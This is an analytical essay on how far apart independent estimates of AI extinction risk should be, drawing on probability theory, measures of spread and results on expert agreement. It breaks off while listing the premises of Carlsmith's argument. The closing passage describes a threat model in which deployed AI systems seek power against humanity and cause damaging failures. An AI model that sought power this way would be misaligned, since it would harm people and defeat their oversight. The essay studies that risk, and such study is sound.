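# How far apart independent expert estimates of AI catastrophe should be

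## The question, the measures of spread and the meanings of independence

For some years AI researchers, forecasters and company executives have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. People in the field call this probability p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates differ enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero. The estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

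Commentators draw two opposite conclusions from how far apart such estimates lie. Some think the range is too wide for the numbers to mean anything. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the estimates vary by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and describe them as guesses that governments should not act on. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reaches a similar conclusion about estimates of human extinction from any cause, and thinks they confuse more than they clarify.

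The same writers also conclude that estimates within the AI safety community are too close together because its members copy one another. Narayanan and Kapoor call that community an echo chamber in which a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause, and they expect published medians to anchor later estimates and narrow their spread. In titotal's illustration, a well-known thinker suggests 5% for some new risk, a few colleagues drift towards 5%, and soon everyone else treats 5% as the moderate position. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, has a related worry about near-certain forecasts of doom, and attributes them partly to the community's habits of thought and partly to a bias affecting which arguments people discover and pass on.

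The two conclusions can both be true, since estimates may vary widely across a whole crowd but cluster within one group. But each depends on how far apart the estimates of competent people working alone would be. If two thermometers in the same room differ by five degrees, we know that at least one is faulty only because sound thermometers agree to within a degree or so. Similarly, a gap between 1% and 20% counts against the people who gave those numbers only if competent people working alone would have landed closer together, and a gap between 10% and 20% suggests copying only if they would have landed further apart. titotal comes close to offering such a benchmark in remarking that, given all the sources of error, one might expect an even wider range than surveys show, but gives no figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also rests on the lack of comparable past events, which would trouble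 them even if everybody answered 5%.

We lack a benchmark for how much spread to expect in people's estimates if each person had reasoned independently about an event with no precedent. Most of these terms need careful definition.

### The probability of something that has never happened

The most familiar kind of probability is a frequency. An insurer who gives a driver a 3% chance of an accident this year has counted accidents among similar drivers. But Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. It also arises for elections, wars and the arrival of machines more capable than people.

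The usual solution is to treat a probability as a degree of belief. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined this in terms of betting. Someone who holds a probability of 10% regards ten cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Nobody could collect on human extinction, so here the bet only defines what the number means. The statistician David Spiegelhalter goes further. In a passage quoted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), he holds that any numerical probability is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and that in most circumstances there is no true quantity behind it. If so, two people can give different probabilities for the same event without either having miscounted.

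A person's prior is the probability they assign before taking a given body of evidence into account, and philosophers disagree about how much freedom reason leaves in choosing one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, orthodox Bayesians require only that a person's probabilities obey the mathematical rules and change correctly when new evidence arrives. On this permissive view, the estimates of flawless reasoners who share all their evidence could show almost any spread. The Uniqueness Thesis, at the opposite extreme, holds that a body of evidence permits exactly one rational probability, so those reasoners would all give the same estimate. Most philosophers hold a view somewhere in between, which allows for reasonable disagreement but does not specify how much.

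Experience limits this freedom for ordinary events in two ways, neither of which is available for an unprecedented event. The more obvious is that people can count past cases. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by perhaps 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses. No asteroid strike has ended a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because size and frequency follow a regular physical relation. For AI, the candidates for comparison are things like animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and choosing among them is itself a matter of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a difference of degree, since no event has a uniquely correct set of precedents.

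The other loss is that nobody can check who is good at this. A person who has called many elections correctly has shown skill only at forecasting elections, and even a long record on mixed questions reveals little about skill with small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Two imaginary forecasters answer separate sets of questions about events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both know every probability exactly. One reports the exact probabilities, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score (both are standard ways of scoring forecasts against what happened). If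 both answered the same questions, the first figure would fall to roughly a hundred thousand, still far more than anybody answers.

### Measures of spread

Spread means how far apart a group's estimates are, and people measure it in several ways that can give opposite answers. The most common measure is the standard deviation in percentage points, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. The interquartile range is the interval that holds the middle half of the estimates, so a few extreme answers barely affect it. Another measure is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, between a high estimate and a low one.

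The remaining measure uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Probabilities of 50%, 41%, 10% and 1% have log-odds of 0, −0.36, −2.20 and −4.60. The steps from 41% to 50% and from 1% to 10% are both nine percentage points, but the second is nearly seven times as large in log-odds.

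Log-odds are a suitable scale for beliefs because the same evidence shifts them by the same amount from any starting point. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely to turn up if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Everyone who accepts that ratio should multiply their odds by ten, which adds 2.30 to their log-odds. In percentage points, the same finding moves a person who began at 0.1% by less than one point and a person who began at 50% by 41 points.

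An invented example with five people in each group shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80% | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20% |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 22.8 | 7.8 |
| Interquartile range | 30% to 70% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Width of that range, orders of magnitude | 0.4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 1.03 | 2.91 |

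Group A is about three times as spread out as group B in percentage points, but group B is almost three times as spread out as group A in log-odds. Both measures are valid, and they serve different purposes. A government that weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent cares about percentage points, where 0.01% and 0.1% are nearly the same number. Someone who wants to know how differently people read the evidence should look at log-odds, where those two estimates are further apart than 30% and 70%. The phrase "orders of magnitude" is suited to describing spread among low estimates, because answers that run from 10% to 90% cover most of the scale but differ by less than a factor of ten.

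For small probabilities, the two logarithmic measures are nearly equivalent, with one order of magnitude equal to about 2.3 units of log-odds. They diverge near certainty, where the ratio between 99% and 90% is only 1.1 but the gap in log-odds is the same as between 10% and 1%, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by a factor of ten. An answer of zero has no finite log-odds, so an analyst calculating a standard deviation must drop it or replace it with a small number, and this choice can change the result considerably. The interquartile range is less affected, as long as fewer than a quarter of the group answer zero.

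No single figure shows the shape of a disagreement. When Field surveyed 111 AI experts, their beliefs fell into two clusters: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Field asked whether they agreed with statements, not for probabilities, but a group split this way could easily produce two tight bunches of estimates, and a standard deviation would not show the gap between them.

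Spread also differs from error and from individual uncertainty. If ten people all answer 5% when the evidence supports 0.1%, the spread is zero, but all ten are wrong by a factor of fifty. A person who says "somewhere between 1% and 30%" is describing their own uncertainty, which can be large even when everyone in the group gives the same best guess.

### What "independent" can mean

People who call a set of estimates independent may mean that the estimators had no contact, that they drew on different evidence, or that their errors are unrelated. People easily confuse these claims. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) begin *Independent Opinions?* with the distinction that matters most here, between opinions that influence each other and opinions that are merely correlated.

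Imagine a hundred people in a hundred towns who never meet, write to each other or see each other's answers. Each has read the same book about AI, and each then works out a probability alone. There has been no contact. The evidence, though, is the same for all of them. If the book contains a mistake that makes catastrophe look ten times likelier than it should, in terms of odds, every reader who trusts it inherits the mistake. Each reader's answer, in log-odds, is then a sum:

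answer = what sound evidence supports + the book's error + the reader's own error

The first two terms are the same for all hundred readers, so the spread depends only on the last. The answers may be close together even though no reader copied another, and nobody can detect the book's error, here 2.30 units, from how close they are.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that if no opinion influences any other, the opinions are independent once we hold fixed every cause they share. This doesn't guarantee that they are independent given only the truth of the matter. For that, the truth would have to be the only thing that affects more than one opinion, which the two philosophers consider a special case of limited practical importance. In one of their examples, a team of doctors all look at the same pregnancy test, which gives a false negative, so adding more doctors would not help.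 In their simple model of yes-or-no questions, the shared evidence sometimes misleads everyone. As the group grows, the chance that a majority is right approaches the share of questions on which the evidence points the right way, rather than 100%. If that share is 70%, the majority in a crowd of a million is right about 70% of the time.

Experts who use different evidence can still make related errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. Those jurors could hear entirely different witnesses and still lean the same way, because the weather is a common cause unrelated to guilt. A shared temperament, or a film that all the estimators saw when young, could similarly push their estimates of AI risk in the same direction.

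Private evidence is evidence that one estimator has and the others lack. Independent reasoning means reaching an estimate without adjusting it to other people's estimates. People who reason independently may still have the same evidence and make related errors, as the hundred readers did. Herding means moving one's stated estimate towards other people's for reasons other than those people's evidence, for instance to avoid looking foolish or because one is influenced by a number heard earlier.

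Experts often influence one another without herding. A researcher who hears a new argument at a conference, finds it sound and revises an estimate has learned something. Someone who adopts a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain has given up independent reasoning but has not herded, because the forecast reflects data that the person lacks. In practice, it is hard for an outsider to distinguish herding from learning or deference. In titotal's imagined community, some members anchor on a famous thinker's 5% and others defer to it because they think the thinker is better informed. The answers would cluster in the same way whichever motive prevailed. If respondents to a survey are asked only for "your probability", it is also unclear whether they report their own reading of the evidence or a figure that already allows for their colleagues' views.

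### One question at a time

A measure of spread makes sense only for answers to the same question, and p(doom) covers several. Extinction means that no humans survive. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Some surveys ask about the loss of most of the future's potential value, which can happen with billions of people alive. Two people who agree about everything might both put extinction at 5%, and extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%. If one answers the narrow question and the other the broad one, they appear to be 20 percentage points apart, or 1.85 in log-odds.

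Public lists of estimates mix questions in this way. Axios lists Hubinger's figure for extinction within ten years alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction, with no date, and the 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assigns to things going "really, really badly". Mixing conditional and overall estimates causes the same problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard talk how likely unimpeded AI development would be to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. A respondent who answers 40%, but sees a 50% chance that governments will step in and prevent the danger, has an overall estimate of 20%.

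Estimates from a single panel can vary widely with the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 5% assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, and 1% assuming slow progress. With rapid progress, the median for this larger catastrophe rose from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100.

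## What probability theory says about how far careful estimates can differ

People who start from the same prior, see the same evidence and make no mistakes must reach the same estimate. The rules of probability allow only one answer for a given prior and body of evidence, just as everyone who multiplies 17 by 23 correctly gets 391. Any spread in estimates must therefore come from different priors, different evidence or error.

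Probability theory limits how far apart private evidence can push experts' estimates and how long the gap can last. It puts almost no limit on how far estimates can differ because experts started from different priors, and when an event has no precedent, there is little evidence to bring those estimates together.

### Agreement among people who share a prior

Two people can disagree without either being mistaken if they have different evidence. A doctor who has examined a patient and a doctor who has only read the file should give different probabilities. But they should agree after a frank conversation. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's estimate, know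 that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people regard every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. They then tell each other only these numbers. Each can work out what the other saw, so both know of one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. The exchange takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. Each then has to guess how much evidence lies behind the other's number, announce a revised number, and learn from the other's revision. Aumann's theorem implies that they keep revising until their numbers match.

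The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's evidence divides this set into parts, and by assumption that person's estimate is the same in every part, so it is also the event's probability across the whole set. The same is true of the second person's estimate. Since the two people share a prior, the event has only one probability across the whole set, so their estimates must be equal.

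Two people can know each other's estimates and still differ. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, and the event happens in the first and the fourth. Ann can tell only whether the truth is among the first two or the last two, so she always says 1/2. Bob can tell only whether the truth is the fourth possibility, so he says 100% if it is and 1/3 if it is not. When the truth is the first possibility, Ann knows that Bob says 1/3 and Bob knows that Ann says 1/2. Their estimates are still not common knowledge, because Bob cannot rule out the third possibility, in which Ann would be unsure whether he had said 1/3 or 100%.

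Aumann thought the theorem might count against the idea of a shared prior, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He also saw another possible explanation, which is that each suspects the other of systematic bias. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found that the proof relies on further assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out, including that it is common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each updates on evidence in the standard way. Lederman constructs six examples in which people with a common prior and common knowledge of each other's estimates still differ because one such assumption fails. An open, long-running disagreement between two AI researchers is therefore weak evidence that their priors differ, and weaker evidence that either is irrational.

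The theorem applies to people who have compared estimates, so it doesn't directly give us the benchmark we want, which is for people who haven't. But it does affect how we should read a narrow range, because estimates can converge without anyone conforming. In the coin example, two people's estimates moved from 2/3 and 1/3 to exactly the same number this way.

### How far private evidence can separate two experts

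To work out how far apart experts can be before they compare notes, we need to define precisely what they have in common. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) defines an expert, from your point of view, as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more than you do, so you would give the same probability if you had their information. Mathematicians call two experts' opinions coherent when both experts fit this description, which means that each has correctly updated the same prior on their own evidence. That evidence can be of any kind, and the two experts' evidence can overlap by any amount.

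Coherence has one immediate consequence. Averaged over everything an expert might learn, the expert's estimate must equal the prior. Someone who starts at 10% and expects to end up at 20% on average should already have moved. Each expert's high estimates must therefore be balanced by low ones, and this restricts how often two experts can end up at opposite ends of the scale. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, found the exact limit. For any d below 1/2,

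chance that two coherent experts differ by at least 1 − d ≤ 2d / (1 + d)

With d = 0.1, the chance of a gap of 90 percentage points or more is at most 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. With d = 0.01, the chance of a gap of 99 points or more is at most 2%. These are the chances before either expert has seen any evidence.

An example with eleven numbered envelopes reaches the 18% limit. Somebody picks one at random, and the event happens if its number is between 1 and 9. The first expert learns only whether the number is 10, and the second learns only whether it is 11. If it is neither, each expert knows that ten envelopes remain and that the event happens in nine of them, so both say 90%. If the number is 10, the first expert says 0%, while the second, who knows only that it is not 11, still says 90%. If the number is 11, the estimates are reversed. The experts are therefore 90 points apart in two cases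 out of eleven, or 18% of the time, even though both reason perfectly.

Burdzy and Pal also give the mirror image of this example, which is closer to the case of a catastrophe. The event now happens only if the number is 10 or 11, so its prior probability is 18%. An expert who hears "no" says 10%, and an expert who hears "yes" says 100%. This 90-point gap appears exactly when the event will happen.

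The average gap is also limited. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that it is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the shared prior. For a prior of 10%, the limit is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The average gap reaches this limit when one expert has learned nothing and the other knows the answer. The first always says 10%. The second says 0% nine times in ten, for a gap of 10 points, and 100% the rest of the time, for a gap of 90. For a prior of 1%, the average gap is at most 2 points, so the chance of a gap of 90 points or more is at most 2.2%.

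These limits on gaps in percentage points hardly restrict disagreement measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose two experts share a prior of 1%, and one learns nothing more. The other has excellent evidence, which lowers the estimate to 0.0001% about 99 times in 100 and raises it to 100% otherwise. The average gap is still only about 2 points, but the two experts are nearly always four orders of magnitude apart. Careful people who start from the same low prior could therefore easily give answers like 1% and 0.0001%, but would seldom give answers like 1% and 95%.

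Large gaps can be much more likely when there are more experts. *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) extends the result to any number of experts. For n experts, the chance that some pair is at least 90 points apart can be as high as n/11, so with eleven experts it can be a certainty. For example, suppose the event has a prior of 50%. One of eleven experts, chosen at random, learns the answer. Another receives a misleading hint, and the other nine receive correct hints. The ten experts with hints can't tell whose is misleading, but they know that nine of the ten are correct, so each says either 90% or 10%. The expert who knows the answer says 100% or 0%, which is always 90 points from the estimate of the expert with the misleading hint.

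The limit of 18% therefore applies to two experts chosen without regard to their answers. It does not apply to Roman Yampolskiy's 99% and Yann LeCun's near-zero, which writers quote together because they are at opposite extremes of a very large group. A gap that wide between the extremes is unremarkable, even if it would be surprising between two random members. A fairer test would draw pairs at random from a survey and average the gaps.

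### What the experts would know if they pooled their evidence

If private evidence causes the spread in a group's estimates, the group as a whole must know a great deal more than any of its members. We can calculate how much more from the spread and check the result against common sense.

Suppose each expert has a private signal about whether a catastrophe will happen. The signal moves the expert's log-odds by some amount x, which is positive if the signal favours catastrophe. Let x follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, centred on m if the catastrophe is coming and on −m if it is not. We cannot choose m and s separately. A signal that moves log-odds by x is, by definition, e^x times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not. For two bell curves of equal width centred on m and −m, the ratio of their heights at x is e^(2mx/s²). The two expressions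 match only if

s² = 2m

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The intuition is that only strong evidence can move well-calibrated people far from their prior, and strong evidence usually points towards the truth. If a group's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, entirely because of private signals, then those signals move members' estimates towards the truth by an average of 0.5 in log-odds.

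Suppose 20 experts have signals that are independent given whether the catastrophe is coming. Dawid and colleagues show that for two such experts, the log-odds add up, with the shared prior counted only once. The same holds for 20. Together, their signals move the log-odds by an average of 20 × 0.5 = 10, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 22,000. From a shared prior of 10%, the pooled estimate would typically be 99.96% if the catastrophe is coming and 0.0005% if it is not. The total shift varies from group to group, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, but it would be in the wrong direction only about once in 80 times. Wider disagreement would imply even more knowledge, because the average shift grows with the square of the spread. If individual experts' log-odds had a standard deviation of 2, five experts would be as informative as these 20.

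Twenty specialists with this modest spread would therefore together hold nearly conclusive evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is hard to believe. If twenty AI researchers spent a month telling one another everything they knew, few people would expect them all to end up almost certain that a catastrophe will happen, or almost certain that it won't. If they would still be uncertain, then private evidence of this kind explains only a small part of their spread, and different priors or errors must explain the rest.

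An outsider who saw only the twenty estimates would also need to know the experts' prior to tell whether the catastrophe is coming. Suppose the estimates average 10% in log-odds terms. If the experts all started at 6%, their evidence raised their estimates and the catastrophe is almost certainly coming, but if they all started at 15%, their evidence lowered them and it is almost certainly not coming.

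The argument depends heavily on the signals being independent given the outcome. Evidence that all twenty share, and know that they share, doesn't weaken the argument, because we can treat it as part of the prior. A hidden common error does weaken it. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, points out that a patient who treats related medical tests as independent evidence will become far too confident. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, similarly notes that a group of experts with related opinions may be worth only a smaller number of independent experts.

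Suppose half of the random variation in every expert's signal comes from an error that all twenty share. If the visible spread is still 1, the twenty signals together now move the log-odds by an average of about 1.9 instead of 10. This would take a 10% prior to about 43% or about 1.6%, depending on the direction. So private evidence could account for a spread of 1 without making the pooled answer nearly certain, but only if the experts also share a large error. The spread would then understate how unreliable they are, because chance would make each expert's log-odds vary by about 1.4, while a survey would show only 1.

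Real groups presumably lie somewhere between complete overlap of information and none. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) recommends something close to a simple average when forecasters have very similar information, and an answer much closer to 0% or 100% when their information does not overlap. In its worked example, the pooled probability rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as the overlap falls. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) studied real forecasters and found that the average forecast from a team of superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, often needed little or no such adjustment. We should expect this if teammates had already absorbed most of one another's evidence.

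### Evidence about the outcome and evidence about a chance

A more basic objection to the pooling argument is that it assumes the signals are about the outcome itself. Perhaps the outcome is not yet determined, and present evidence bears only on how likely a catastrophe is, just as we can learn about a coin's bias from earlier tosses while the next toss remains undecided.

Suppose twenty people regard every bias of a coin as equally likely, and each sees one toss that the others don't. Fourteen see heads and put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Six see tails and put it at 1/3. Their tosses are evidence about the coin's bias, and in a model that Dawid and colleagues present, the correct pooled probability of heads is (1 + 14)/(2 + 20), or 68%. If we instead treated the estimates as independent signals about the next toss, each head would double the odds and each tail would halve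 them, giving odds of 2^8, or 256 to 1, and a probability of 99.6%. A million such observers could together learn the bias almost exactly and still be unsure about the next toss.

The objection refutes the claim that pooling evidence would make experts nearly certain about what will happen. Whether AI causes a catastrophe probably depends in part on decisions that nobody has made yet, and no one can have private evidence about those today. But private evidence still makes estimates differ only until people share it, whether it concerns an outcome or a chance. Once the twenty observers share their tosses, they all say 68%, which is further from the prior than the 57% average of their individual estimates. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) prove in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that this always happens in the coin model when equally informed experts have only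 private evidence, because each estimate gives weight to the prior and a simple average counts it repeatedly. The effect is smaller when the experts already share some evidence. The objection doesn't affect the limits on coherent opinions, which hold whatever the evidence concerns.

Private evidence is therefore a poor explanation for disagreements that persist after years of published argument, unless the evidence is hard to share. Some evidence is confidential, such as unreleased results from inside an AI company. Other evidence is hard to put into words, such as the feel for a system's behaviour that comes from working with it every day. Someone who attributes a lasting gap to private evidence has to argue that one of these two kinds is strong enough to explain it.

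### How shared evidence reconciles different priors

People who start from different priors can share all their evidence and still be far apart. If they agree about how strong a finding is, it moves their log-odds by the same amount, so the gap between their log-odds stays the same. The gap in percentage points can close, but only when the evidence is strong enough to overwhelm both priors. Suppose two people begin at 1% and 50%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 10,000 brings them to 99.0% and 99.99%, which for most purposes is agreement. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten brings them to 9% and 91%, widening the gap from 49 percentage points to 82.

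With enough evidence, though, opinions do converge. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people's priors agree on which sequences of events are impossible, and both people watch the same endless stream of observations, then with probability one their predictions about the rest of the stream will become practically identical. This is why statisticians with different priors can agree about road accidents. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and the observations have to be informative about the thing in dispute. Forecasters have no past cases of human extinction to learn from, and they would not survive the first one to learn from it.

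We can see how much this matters in the simplest model of a rare event. Suppose the event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening each year, and a person begins by treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n years in which the event has not happened, the probability that it happens next year is

1 / (n + 2)

This is a case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. The binomial model of Dawid and colleagues generalizes it. Two positive numbers, a and b, describe a person's prior, and after k events in n years the probability for next year is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Laplace's rule sets both a and b to 1, so the estimate before any data is 0.5. A second person with a = 0.1 and b = 1.9 begins at 0.05, ten times lower.

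| Shared record | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| 80 years, no events | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 800 years, no events | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 years, 20 events | 2.1% | 2.0% |

As the quiet years accumulate, both people lower their estimates toward zero. The gap in percentage points narrows, but the estimates remain exactly one order of magnitude apart after 80 years, 800 years or any longer period. That ratio shrinks only if the event occurs. Twenty occurrences would almost eliminate the difference, but an unprecedented event has had none.

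The choice of reference class, the record on which an estimate is based, makes an even larger difference. Electronic computers have existed for roughly 80 years without causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/82, or about 1.2%, for the coming year. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years without going extinct from any cause, which gives 1/200,002, or about 0.0005%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 2,400, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. Over the next 80 years, the chances are about 50% and 0.04%. Someone who counted only the four years since the release of ChatGPT would get 17% for the coming year.

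None of these figures is a serious estimate of AI risk. The rule assumes that every year in the record resembles the next one, but we can learn little about the AI systems of 2026 from the computers of the 1950s, and for nearly all of human history there were no computers. Nobody would be alive to record human extinction either, so any observer will find a record without one, however dangerous the past was. A careful person would adjust for all this, but the adjustments are judgements too, and we have no run of past cases from which to tell who makes them well. An estimate with several uncertain steps requires judgements like these at every step. Even in economics, where data are plentiful, much of the disagreement about the distant future seems to come from different priors.

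The two people who chose different records have no private evidence, since each knows how long computers and humans have existed. Neither made an arithmetic mistake. Neither copied anyone, so their estimates are independent in the sense that matters for the benchmark, but they still differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Whether one body of evidence permits several answers

Philosophers disagree about whether these two people can both be reasonable. If the Uniqueness Thesis is right, at least one of them has reasoned badly. Permissivists, who reject the thesis, think both may be fully rational.

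The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of uniqueness. As Aumann reports the argument, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference should come from a difference in what they know. A related argument is that without uniqueness, the choice of a probability would be arbitrary. If the evidence permitted both 1% and 20%, a person who held 1% would have to admit that 20% was just as good an answer. It would then be hard to explain why the person should act on 1%, or why picking a number by lot would be any worse.

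Permissivists reply that nobody has found a rule that identifies the one correct prior. The obvious candidate, treating all possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing about them, gives different results depending on how we describe the possibilities. If every annual chance of catastrophe between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there is a 90% probability that the true chance is above 10% a year. If every order of magnitude between one in a million and 1 is equally likely, that probability falls to about 17%. Both descriptions look neutral. Permissivists can also deny that the choice of prior is arbitrary, because someone who picks the prior they find more plausible is not choosing at random, even if another person finds it less plausible.

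Defenders of uniqueness can answer that the rule may exist even though we haven't found it. They also have to explain why sensible people disagree so persistently. Lederman gives the examples of jurors who still disagree after debating a verdict honestly through a long trial, and scientists who still disagree after exchanging views for decades. If rational people share a prior, Aumann's theorem seems to imply that these people are irrational, which is hard to accept. Lederman's answer is that rational people can share a prior without having common knowledge that they do, and in that case the theorem does not apply.

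A moderate position is that people have similar priors only within particular groups and subjects. Lederman suggests that a similar education might give scientists the same priors about their own field, while other people's priors differ. If so, the benchmark should depend on the group. Researchers who trained in the same way could give similar estimates of AI risk without copying one another, and we should expect estimates to vary more in a panel that also included economists, historians and engineers.

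The dispute has a limited effect on how wide a spread to predict, because both sides should expect a gap like the one between 1.2% and 0.0005%. Even if there is one correct prior, nobody knows how to calculate it, so careful people working alone would arrive at different answers. A believer in uniqueness would call the gap error, while a permissivist might call it reasonable disagreement.

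## How a chain of uncertain steps widens the spread

Many estimates of AI catastrophe are products of several probabilities. The estimator lists events that would all have to happen, gives each one a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Some analysts of nuclear escalation use the same method, and the feedback formula for climate sensitivity magnifies small disagreements in a related way. Careful estimators working independently can start from different priors at every step, so their differences accumulate.

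Small disagreements about each step compound quickly. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. One person thinks each is 50% likely given the ones before it, and another thinks each is 70% likely. Neither would find the other's estimate for any single step strange. But their overall estimates are 1.6% and 11.8%, which differ by a factor of more than seven.

### The spread of a product

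Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log of an overall estimate is the sum of the logs of its steps. Suppose there are k steps, and people's answers to each have a standard deviation of s in the natural logarithm of the probability. Let r be the correlation between one person's answers to any two steps. It is 0 if a high answer to one step tells us nothing about that person's other answers, and 1 if the answers always rise and fall together. The variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) has k terms of s², one for each step, and k(k − 1) terms of r s², for the way the steps move together:

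variance of the log of the product = k s² (1 + (k − 1) r)

If s = 0.5 and a typical answer to one step is 40%, about half the group will answer between 29% and 56%, which is an ordinary amount of disagreement. For six steps with r = 0, the variance of the log of the product is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22. The middle 90% of a bell curve spans 3.29 standard deviations, which here is a factor of about 56, compared with about five for a single step. If the typical overall estimate is 5%, the middle 90% of estimates range from about 0.7% to 38%.

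With r = 0.3, the variance rises to 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 and the standard deviation to about 1.94, so the middle 90% of estimates span a factor of about 580. The spread widens even though people disagree no more about any individual step, because each person's high and low answers cancel out less.

r can be pictured as a general optimism or pessimism that affects every answer. Someone who trusts institutions to notice danger, or who distrusts dramatic stories about the future, will give lower probabilities at several steps. With r = 0.3, this outlook accounts for only 30% of the variation in answers to any one step, but 72% of the variation in the product, because it pushes all six answers in the same direction. Two people could compare their estimates step by step, find only mild differences, and never discuss the outlook responsible for most of the gap between their final estimates. r describes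 how one person's answers relate to each other, so a positive r doesn't imply that people copied one another.

The bell curve is a poor approximation for steps with answers near 100%, because probabilities can't go higher. If the typical answer to a step is 80% and s is 0.5, the curve puts about a third of people above 100%. It can also put the product above 100%. With r = 0.3 and a typical estimate of 5%, the middle 90% of estimates would run from 0.2% to 121%. Real answers bunch up below 100% but can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the distribution has a long tail of very low estimates. A single answer of 0.1% at one step can outweigh a person's answers to all the other steps.

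In this model, the spread grows with the number of separate things people are unsure about, so listing more steps doesn't by itself create disagreement. If someone splits a 50% step into two, the two new probabilities must be higher and multiply to 50% to be consistent, as 70% and 71% roughly do. People's estimates for these smaller steps should also vary less.

### Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

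The best-documented chain of this kind is in a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

- Timelines, 65%: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of how to gain power over people.
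- Incentives, 80%: there are strong incentives to build such systems.
- Alignment difficulty, 40%: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
- Damaging failures, 65%: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
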